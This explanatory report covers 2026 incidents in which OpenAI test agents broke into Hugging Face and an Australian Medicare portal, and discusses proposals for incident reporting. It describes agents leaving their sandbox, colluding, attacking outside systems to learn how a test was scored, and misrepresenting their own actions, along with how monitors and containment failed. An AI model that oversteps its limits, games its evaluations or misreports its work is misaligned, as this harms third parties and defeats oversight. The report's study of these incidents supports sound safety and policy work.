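**Events are recognisable.** A pilot knows the altitude that the controller assigned, so she knows when she has left it. Breaches by AI agents that work under written limits can be almost as easy to recognise. If an operator confines an agent to one network and the agent leaves it, the logs can show the breach even if nobody was hurt, and software can flag it without anyone volunteering a report. A wrongly refused insurance claim or a missed tumour is much harder to recognise, as the hospital figures suggest. The volume of reports is also a problem. If each of the roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users who show signs of a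 mental health crisis in a given week led to one report, the system would receive reports at about 245 times NASA's 2023 rate, and analysts would have to work from samples.

**Reporters are protected.** A pilot fears for her licence, and the FAA can promise not to suspend it. AI engineers have no licence, but they risk their jobs, and their employers risk lawsuits and bad publicity. A regulator's promise does not remove these risks, though a safe harbour in US federal policy now covers some of the employers' risks. Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar planes, so a report without names could come from any of them. But only a few companies train the most capable models, so a description of a model's unusual behaviour may be enough to identify its developer. A reporting system for AI would therefore need to strictly control who reads the reports and protect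 employees from their own company.

**Causes recur.** AI has one advantage here. Thousands of organisations may use the same model, so a fault that one of them reports is likely to affect the others. But developers replace models often, and a model may be gone by the time analysts understand its fault. They may also be unable to explain the fault, because neural networks are hard to interpret. Failures in how people run the systems can recur even after a model is replaced. Knight's staff ignored 97 e-mails, CrowdStrike released a file to every customer at once, and Waymo's emergency hotline depended on staff who were busy with its cars. An AI company could learn from all three cases without knowing the software involved, so reports of this kind may be the most useful to collect.

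A developer can correct a model on its own servers much faster than an airline can modify its fleet, but the correction does not reach downloaded copies or competitors' models with the same weakness. The FAA can compel every airline to make a change, but it left the Washington route in place despite years of reports. An AI reporting system with no regulator behind it would depend on the goodwill of the companies that receive its alerts, and few of them have responded to the AI Incident Database. The system could at least require each developer to name a person who must reply to alerts by a fixed date and explain any decision not to act.

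## The response to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI learned that the agents were its own a week after the intrusion ended, and then invited outside researchers to examine part of the evidence.

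### Nine days from the break-in to its source

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The dates for the end of the attack and for Hugging Face's later report come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the break-in |
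|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in a hacking test, and they let the test continue | −14 |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected server offline | −6 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | −4 |
| 11 July | Agents first obtain data from inside Hugging Face's production systems | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | 2 |
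| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | 6 |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI; staff begin to stop the tests | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | 10 |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline | 16 |
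| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and the outside researchers publish theirs | 46 |

The agents first got data out at 04:38 on 11 July, and the last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face therefore detected the intrusion in less than 58 hours. OpenAI's alert came eight days and seven hours after the break-in. Once OpenAI found the link, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later, so nearly all of its delay came before it understood what had happened.

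The alert of 19 July concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, not Hugging Face, and OpenAI found the connection to the breach while investigating them. If those agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to find that connection.

### Why the victim noticed first

Hugging Face had an easier detection task than OpenAI, because a stranger running commands on its production servers is always a bad sign. It uses a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise, and says it found the intrusion by connecting several signals. But according to noze's summary of the later report, several monitoring tools raised alerts that were rated less severe than they should have been, and nobody connected them during the attack. These accounts can both be true if Hugging Face connected the signals only afterward. The two busiest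 days of the attack were a Saturday and a Sunday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI's test asked agents to hack, so signs of hacking looked normal. On 27 June the staff who investigated the alert found that it came from the test, and the on-call team advised them that they didn't need to stop the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team had seen agents messaging each other and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know how significant this was. They repaired the flaw they had found and resumed testing.

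Under the earlier formula for harm, most of OpenAI's delay was in deciding what to do. Its staff had noticed the activity two weeks before the break-in and chose to let it continue.

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors to catch this kind of behaviour knowing what had happened in the incident. An earlier page would also have achieved little if staff had judged it the way they judged the 27 June alert.

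OpenAI therefore now expects staff to pause the activity when a severe alert arrives, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This works only if false alarms are rare. If a test launches 20,000 agents, staff would have two false alarms to check if the monitor wrongly flags one agent in 10,000, but 200 if it wrongly flags one in 100. With 200, they would probably start to ignore the alerts, as Knight Capital's staff ignored their e-mails.

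### How two companies found they had one incident

Hugging Face knew early that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but not which model the agent used. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that the company believed it had stopped the attack before the humans who started it joined in. This was a reasonable guess because nobody had seen an attack like this without a human behind it. The agents had also gone through other companies' services and other people's accounts, so the traffic did not come from an obvious OpenAI address.

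OpenAI had no reason to suspect itself either. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had taken them. The two companies then found the same OpenAI server name and outside account in both investigations. Willison (2026) calls this exchange his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, because OpenAI discovered its responsibility through a routine request.

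The companies could perhaps have connected their incidents sooner. OpenAI had written to Hugging Face on 17 July, and Hugging Face's evidence contained the name of an OpenAI server, although its analysts may not have decoded that part by then. A victim could routinely send the server names and accounts it finds to the companies that own them. A developer could keep a searchable record of every outside address its agents contact, so that it could tell a victim within minutes whether a given address is in it. Neither measure requires the companies to know beforehand that their incidents are connected.

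### Evidence, repairs and warnings

Hugging Face preserved much of the evidence. While it was cutting off the attack, it recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server they had used. With the help of AI, its staff reconstructed about 17,600 actions from these logs in hours rather than days. The commercial models they tried first refused to analyse the attack commands, because the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. This also kept the stolen credentials on its own computers. It now advises other companies to choose and test such a fallback before they need it.

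OpenAI held the rest of the evidence. On 5 July it had saved the affected server's storage before a rebuild erased the agents' messages from the working copy. It later saved the files the agents had stored outside the company, and it hired CrowdStrike to check its findings.

Hugging Face reported the breach to the police and the public, advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, and promised to contact affected customers directly. It eventually found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets connected to hacking tests. OpenAI reported the security flaws to JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited at OpenAI. In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and said it was notifying the services' owners. It also added Hugging Face to a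 programme that gives vetted security teams access to its models for defence.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control, to investigate the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation unusually clearly.

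| | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Time at OpenAI | Six days in three visits between 29 July and 16 August; the original plan was two days |
| Evidence | More than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later |
| Outside the scope | Earlier events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs |
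| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning |
| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |

They concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some joined even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task.

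The most useful finding by Wijk and colleagues was that most of the agents seemed to want to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face had inferred from its own logs that they came to steal the answers. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Only the agents' reasoning, which a victim never sees, could have revealed their motive.

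Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale misrepresentations of what an agent had done. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had altered the logs its monitors use. These statements are hard to reconcile fully, but an intact log can still mislead if it doesn't match what the computer carried out. Investigators therefore need a second record from outside the agent's reach, such as the network logs Hugging Face kept.

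The investigation had weaknesses besides its scope. The transcripts were so long that the three researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they said these agents were often unreliable. A small part of the relevant activity was also missing from the data.

The greatest limitation of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues was that it did not examine what OpenAI's staff did. The period it covered included the decision of 27 June to let the test continue, but OpenAI's handling was out of scope, so the only account of that decision is the company's own. An NTSB investigation would treat the operator's decisions as a central question, and the NTSB doesn't need an invitation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

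### What an investigation of an AI agent needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan proposed a framework for such investigations in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). They trace an agent's failures to the system itself (such as its training), the context it worked in (such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page), and errors in its reasoning (such as misunderstanding a request). To tell these causes apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used. They recommend that developers and deployers keep this information and give it to investigators on request.

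In the Hugging Face case the information was spread among several companies:

| Information | What it revealed | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the agents' actions at the victim | What the agents opened and took | Hugging Face |
| The agents' reasoning and messages | That they had cooperated, and why they attacked | OpenAI, which shared much of it with METR and Redwood |
| Training records and safeguard settings | That training had rewarded similar shortcuts, and that the test ran with reduced safeguards | OpenAI |
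| Details of the tools | Flaws in the software around the test | OpenAI and JFrog |

All three kinds of cause were present. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for bypassing the intended task. The context was a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The error in reasoning was the false assumption about scoring. An investigator with only the victim's logs would have found none of these causes and might have recommended stronger protection for the answers, even though most of the agents no longer needed them.

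According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to go further and establish whether the agents deceived people, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned repairs would work. Investigators can't answer the questions about other circumstances and planned repairs from logs alone. They have to run experiments on the model, so the developer has to keep it. OpenAI moved the main model involved, a research prototype it never meant to release, into restricted storage, so these experiments are still possible.

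METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could supply basic facts sooner. In this case, the first outside visit began nine days after OpenAI found the link, and the results became public 28 days after that.

### Stopping, pausing and restarting

OpenAI began to stop the tests five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July and blocked new ones by the next day. Finding and stopping every copy of the main model took ten days from the alert, because an operator can only shut down the copies it knows about. By 23 July staff had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had since discovered. OpenAI is now building a tool that finds and halts tests by type of agent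 or task.

It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this pause lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Astra is the flagship model it was then preparing. OpenAI set several conditions for resuming work:

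- Monitors must read the chain of thought in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model involved in the breach, uses tools. For models of Astra's class they must also cover all other work with tools.
- Code written by a model must run in more isolated environments with tighter limits on internet access.
- Smaller training runs and tests must first provide evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards.
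- Staff must clear each kind of work separately, and even lower-risk hacking tests do not restart automatically.

These conditions are much stricter than those for the restart on 7 July. OpenAI resumed testing that day after repairing the known flaw, but nobody had established whether the agents could find another route to the internet. Agents had regained access by 00:06 on 8 July. The new conditions add monitors to catch what gets through, on the assumption that some barrier will fail.

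However, OpenAI's post of 26 August gives no figure for how much evidence is enough. Suppose 10,000 agents complete the smaller runs and none breaks out. By the rule from the first section, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, so nine agents might break out of a test with 30,000. OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems under the instructions and controls of its public products. A 100-fold reduction would still have left seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack. Seven may be enough, because in July a single agent's discovery could equip hundreds of others. Small runs are also a poor test of behaviour that appears only when many agents work together.

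OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the conditions. METR and Redwood had not assessed the planned repairs, which were outside the scope of their review, and the largest run restarted two days after they published. By contrast, when California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, the company needed the regulator's approval to get them back.

### Did OpenAI lose control?

Whether the breach counts as a "loss of control" depends on how strictly one uses the term. Bengio and colleagues apply it to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The breach doesn't meet that definition, because OpenAI could shut the agents down once it decided to. The agents also had a narrow aim. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

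The counterargument is that OpenAI had the means to stop its agents throughout the attack but did not use them. For more than a week after the break-in, nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off access. Many of the agents' runs had already stopped the day before, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine.

OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" in July and a "warning shot" in August, when it also wrote that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". That leaves open whether the breach was one. The choice of term matters because an emergency plan reserved for AI that nobody can stop would not have applied in July. US guidance published in October 2026 avoids this problem by using the term "control incident" for any event in which an agent takes significant actions nobody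 instructed and breaches its operator's limits, a definition the July breach clearly meets.

### Praise and criticism

Delangue thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, though in a statement published in OpenAI's own announcement. Wijk and colleagues called the access they received "an excellent precedent", and OpenAI gave them more access than it first offered. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends both companies for correcting their accounts as they learned more. He argues that a dated correction preserves a record of what an organisation knew at each point, and that the real failure would be to change a claim silently.

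Critics concentrated on what OpenAI had known before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) adds that the technical report leaves open what standards and controls the industry should adopt. The timing of the disclosure also deserves criticism. In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. It published a full account of them five weeks later. Beyond anything the reporting laws required, OpenAI decided what to publish and when.

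The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why the US had not charged OpenAI under its computer crime law, and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. He compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control and led to the conviction of its author, Robert Morris. Morris, however, had deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, and the appeal court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the access, not the damage. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended its agents to enter Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove intentional access. Carelessness in running a test might support a civil claim, but the computer crime law was written for human intruders and does not easily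 fit a company whose software broke in on its own.

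## The Australian Medicare portal breach and warning across borders

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running in internal training and testing broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government in September. The breach did little direct harm, but the warning came late and from another country, and no law required OpenAI to send it.

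### Eighty-three days

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. When the agent could not get some of the data, it entered an old Medicare statistics portal without permission and copied non-public files. The timeline below comes mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November. Dates are in Australian time.

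| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email at 2:12 p.m. | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
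| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has made the breach public, and his department publishes the terms of a review | 97 |

The delay is 84 days if counted from 18 June, the US date on which the agent got in. Detection took 54 of the 83 days, and OpenAI took another 29 days to send an email.

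OpenAI detected the breach only because it went back through billions of training and test runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Faster detection would have required live monitoring in June. The 29-day delay is harder to excuse, because by then the company knew whose website it was. During that time it published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government was formally told, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an AI-edited compilation of other outlets' reports. Altman later conceded to Albanese that OpenAI had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which drew on BBC reporting.

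The agent had finished long before August, so the delay did not prolong its activity, but it did leave the portal open to anyone else who found the same flaw. If the chance of that was 0.5% a day, it would add up to about 34% over the 83 days before OpenAI wrote. The chance would have been about 24% if OpenAI had written on the day it detected the breach, and about 14% if it had detected the breach immediately but still taken 29 days to write. Both delays were worth shortening, and a notice within two days of the breach would have cut the chance to 1%.

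The government lost time too. OpenAI emailed a public inbox for reporting security flaws, which staff check once a day, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff saw the email after almost 36 hours and began testing the claim after the weekend. Their handling would have been reasonable for a stranger's tip, but OpenAI was reporting its own intrusion and held the evidence, so the email should have gone straight to the agency's round-the-clock security centre. A separate inbox for such notices, with someone on call, would cost very little.

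Late notice was not unique to Australia. Two outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitors, discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, according to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*.

### What the agent took and what OpenAI admitted

The email to Services Australia said that the model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in. The health statistics the model copied were totals, not individual records, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

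Albanese said much the same in September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), and in November he called the effect on privacy "minor". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the agents had also entered three other government systems. The public largely has to trust the assessment of harm, because OpenAI's evidence comes from its own logs and the government has not published its findings.

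The government objected more to the delay. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), acknowledging that its models had entered government websites without authorisation and that "we also should have handled our response better".

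On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the breach should not have happened and that the company's response had fallen short. He said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that sounds if they use the internet in unexpected ways. He credited this system with a faster warning to the state of New South Wales, which OpenAI notified within 48 hours after an agent got into a research database at the state's crime statistics office. If the 48 hours ran from detection, the comparable figure in the Medicare case is 29 days. Either way, the warning was much faster, though OpenAI was under national scrutiny at the time.

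OpenAI and Anthropic also told parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report breaches by their agents, and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. Australia's existing reporting laws are strict, but they apply to the victim. An operator of critical infrastructure must report a serious cyber incident within 12 hours of becoming aware of it, and an organisation that loses personal data must tell the people at risk of serious harm. The Medicare breach exposed a gap in these laws, because for 83 days the victim did not know about it and the company that had caused it had no duty to report it.

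### What Australia has decided and what it is considering

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review, together with the cyber security agencies, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. In PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the government asked for recommendations on reporting duties and thresholds, on how agencies share information, on what AI firms must disclose during an incident, on whether existing offences and penalties deter such incidents, and on the security of government networks.

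On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations, several of which are worded more weakly than he suggested in his announcement. He said they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the third recommendation is only that the government "consider" it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published text creates no duty and sets no start date.

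| Measure | What the government has published or announced | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of AI incidents by a deadline | Recommendation 3 asks it to consider this for cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions | Not law, and no deadline chosen |
| Legal protection for companies that report | Recommendation 4 asks it to explore protections, including for reports of near misses | Not law |
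| An AI safety regulator with power to impose large penalties | Albanese announced it | Planned, with legislation due in 2027 |
| Duties such as security controls, independent testing and rapid notice | The government listed six for AI companies | Under consideration |
| Criminal offences | Recommendation 8 asks departments to consider options | Under consideration |

In September a minister hoped to introduce the bills before the end of 2026, but by November the government was planning to do so in 2027. In October a bipartisan parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese recommending independent safety audits and clear reporting deadlines for developers, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. The committee's full report was due on 30 November, as Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) notes.

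A possible "failure to prevent" offence would apply if a company's model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Australian law already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. Prosecutors would need to prove only that the company was careless, so the question of intent that arises over Hugging Face would not matter. Bot Mutiny quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who said that AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough" and that the people in charge should be criminally liable.

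The new offence would work against the protections in recommendation 4. A company that discovers an intrusion nobody else has noticed would be more reluctant to report it if the report could start a prosecution. Aviation avoids much of this problem by keeping pilots' reports away from the regulator. Australia's model is its existing "limited use" rule, which restricts what government can do with information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents but still lets regulators build a case with evidence they gather themselves. This protection may not be enough to get AI breaches reported, since the developer often holds the only evidence. One solution would be to make the penalty for concealing a breach much larger than the penalty for causing one by accident.

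The government has not said whether the June breach would have been illegal under the new rules, and Albanese did not directly answer when journalists asked. According to HeadTopics, the federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government also withheld the review, and that Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the 18 recommendations address everything the reviewers found.

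### Would an AI crisis plan have helped?

Months before the breach became public, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler, policy specialists at the Australian charity Good Ancestors, proposed a dedicated AI crisis plan in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*. The government states in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* that it is preparing for AI incidents and that its general crisis management framework applies to them. That framework assigns each kind of hazard to a minister and a national plan. Grundy and Sadler argue that AI incidents fit none of its categories well, and that officials would probably treat them as cyber incidents because that is the closest category.

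The framework defines a cyber incident by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these. Under a cyber plan, the cyber security minister would lead a response that mainly needs biologists, public health officials and the chatbot's developer. If a model copies itself and resists shutdown, the danger comes from its behaviour, and patching the computers it has reached may not stop it. Officials who start with a cyber plan would call in the wrong people and lose time finding the right ones.

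The proposal would make AI incidents a separate category with their own plan. The plan would specify who can order a company to restrict a model, return to an earlier version or cut off the model's computing power, and which essential services those measures would disrupt. The government would build relationships with AI companies, data centre operators and foreign officials before an incident, above all in the US, and rehearse with them. It would also review its critical infrastructure law, which does not treat the computing behind advanced AI as a distinct source of risk.

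The Medicare breach supports only part of this argument. It was a cyber incident by the existing definition, since an outsider read confidential files, and the cyber agencies were the right ones to handle it, so a new category would have changed little. The breach gives much more support to the proposal's point about relationships. Grundy and Sadler had warned that the AI companies' first contact with Australia's crisis coordinators should not come during a crisis, and OpenAI's first notice went to an inbox for strangers. An agreed telephone number would have prevented most of the delay inside government, and the existing cyber plan could include one. The case for a separate plan is stronger for incidents that have not yet happened, such as the two above, and there it seems sound. A government could start by adding an AI annex to its cyber plan and run exercises to find out where it fails.

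### Who must warn whom?

When a company in one country harms people in another, it can write directly to the victim, as OpenAI did, or tell its own government, which passes the warning to the other government. Writing directly is faster, but the company has to be willing to do it and has to find the right person. Governments already have contacts with each other and can compel companies in their own countries to report.

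International law has some general principles on warning other states. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it had not warned British warships about mines in its waters, which it must have known were there. Because the duty falls on states and depends on what they know, Australia would have had a claim against the US only if American officials had known of the breach and kept quiet, and nothing suggests that they did. Covering cases like this one requires a specific agreement, and three existing arrangements show different ways to write one.

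| | Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | OECD reporting framework for AI incidents, 2025 | US-China AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warns whom | A government warns affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Nobody in particular; it standardises what a report contains | Each of the two governments warns the other |
| What triggers a warning | A release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety there | No trigger of its own | An AI incident |
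| Force | Treaty | Voluntary | Political agreement |

**The nuclear convention.** A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout two days later, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only that evening. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed within five months. It requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of what happened, when and where. The state must then supply what it knows about the cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather, radiation measurements, protective measures and how the release is likely to spread, and update this information as the event develops. Each state names a contact who can be reached at any hour.

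Two features of the rule would transfer well to AI. Possible harm abroad triggers the duty to notify, regardless of fault, so a state can give notice without admitting that anyone did wrong. The first notice can also be incomplete. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to send a first notice on 12 August with what it knew, and the details later.

The convention's record is mixed. Japan told the IAEA of the Fukushima emergency on the day it began in March 2011, but the agency's head soon travelled to Tokyo to ask for faster and fuller information. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but the Russian authorities denied any accident there, and no state reported a release. The levels in Europe were harmless, so the duty to notify may not have applied, but the case shows that a state can stay silent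 without penalty even when its neighbours have measured the evidence.

An AI treaty would probably do worse on this point. Radiation can be measured from outside, whereas Services Australia had no sign of the agent's visit until OpenAI wrote to it. A reactor is in one country, but an agent's developer, the computers it runs on and its victim may be in three, so a treaty would have to specify which government gives notice. The developer's home country is the natural choice, because usually only the developer can connect the agent to the harm.

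The OECD published its common reporting framework in February 2025. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident, such as the type and severity of harm, the industry affected and the AI system involved. Seven are mandatory. With shared criteria, an Australian regulator could combine its reports with a Japanese regulator's and see that both sets concern the same model. PM&C's terms of reference mention Australia's work on a global approach to incident reporting standards, which would need shared criteria like these.

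The framework sets no deadline for reporting and names no one to receive reports, so it would not have produced a warning about the Medicare portal. The OECD's separate incident monitor doesn't fill this gap because it works from news. An August 2026 entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), lists press reports that OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks. This entry may be useful to people who study AI companies, but victims need to hear about an incident before journalists do.

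On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A day later, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

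Such a channel could prevent a misunderstanding about who attacked whom. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, Chinese analysts might trace the traffic to the US and suspect a state attack. Hugging Face needed nine days to learn whose agents had attacked it, which would be a long time in a dispute between nuclear powers. A message explaining that the agent came from a company's test and that the company had stopped it could ease tensions. But a government that had attacked on purpose would send the same message. To be believed, the sender would have to include evidence that the other side can check against its own records, such as the agent's logs and the addresses it used. Companies may be reluctant to give those to a foreign government.

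A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call between the countries' defence ministers and China declined. An AI channel would be most useful if technical staff also used it for minor incidents, since officials who have exchanged routine messages for a year are more likely to trust an alarming one.

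### Why rivals might share, and why states hold back

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, argues that competitors should cooperate on managing AI's risks because this work often benefits every party with little loss of competitive advantage, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Its research priorities include shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents, but they are not policy and don't commit the contributors' employers to report anything.

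The events of 2026 offer some direct evidence for the claim, since one published incident led two rivals to look for the same fault in their own systems. After the Hugging Face breach became public, OpenAI searched its old training and test runs and found the Medicare breach. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records, and its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that it had found no similar cases on Australian sites.

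The obstacle is that the company that reports bears the cost and the others get the benefit. Suppose a report costs a developer $1 million in lawyers and bad publicity, and saves each of four rivals $500,000. If all five report one incident each, every one of them pays $1 million and saves $2 million. But a developer that keeps quiet while the others report saves the $2 million without paying anything, so companies tend to stop reporting under a voluntary scheme. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic say they would accept a legal duty, which would bind their competitors too. It is also easy to support a law in general, so their views on its deadlines and penalties will be more informative.

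States have their own reasons to stay silent. A warning can reveal a security flaw before anyone has fixed it, which justifies telling the victim privately first and the public later. It can also expose what a country's intelligence services can detect, invite claims for compensation, or embarrass a company the government regards as a national asset. A government that uses AI agents for spying has a further reason, since admitting to an accident may lead others to ask about its deliberate intrusions. Australia, the injured party in this case, withheld its own review.

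Public health rules partly address the problem of governments staying silent. The first cases of SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. The International Health Regulations, as revised in 2005, require a state to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. They also let the WHO act on reports from other sources and ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state must give a first reply within 24 hours. An equivalent rule for AI would let a country that finds traces of an unknown agent ask the governments where the likely developers are based about it, and would require those governments to check with the companies and answer by the next day.

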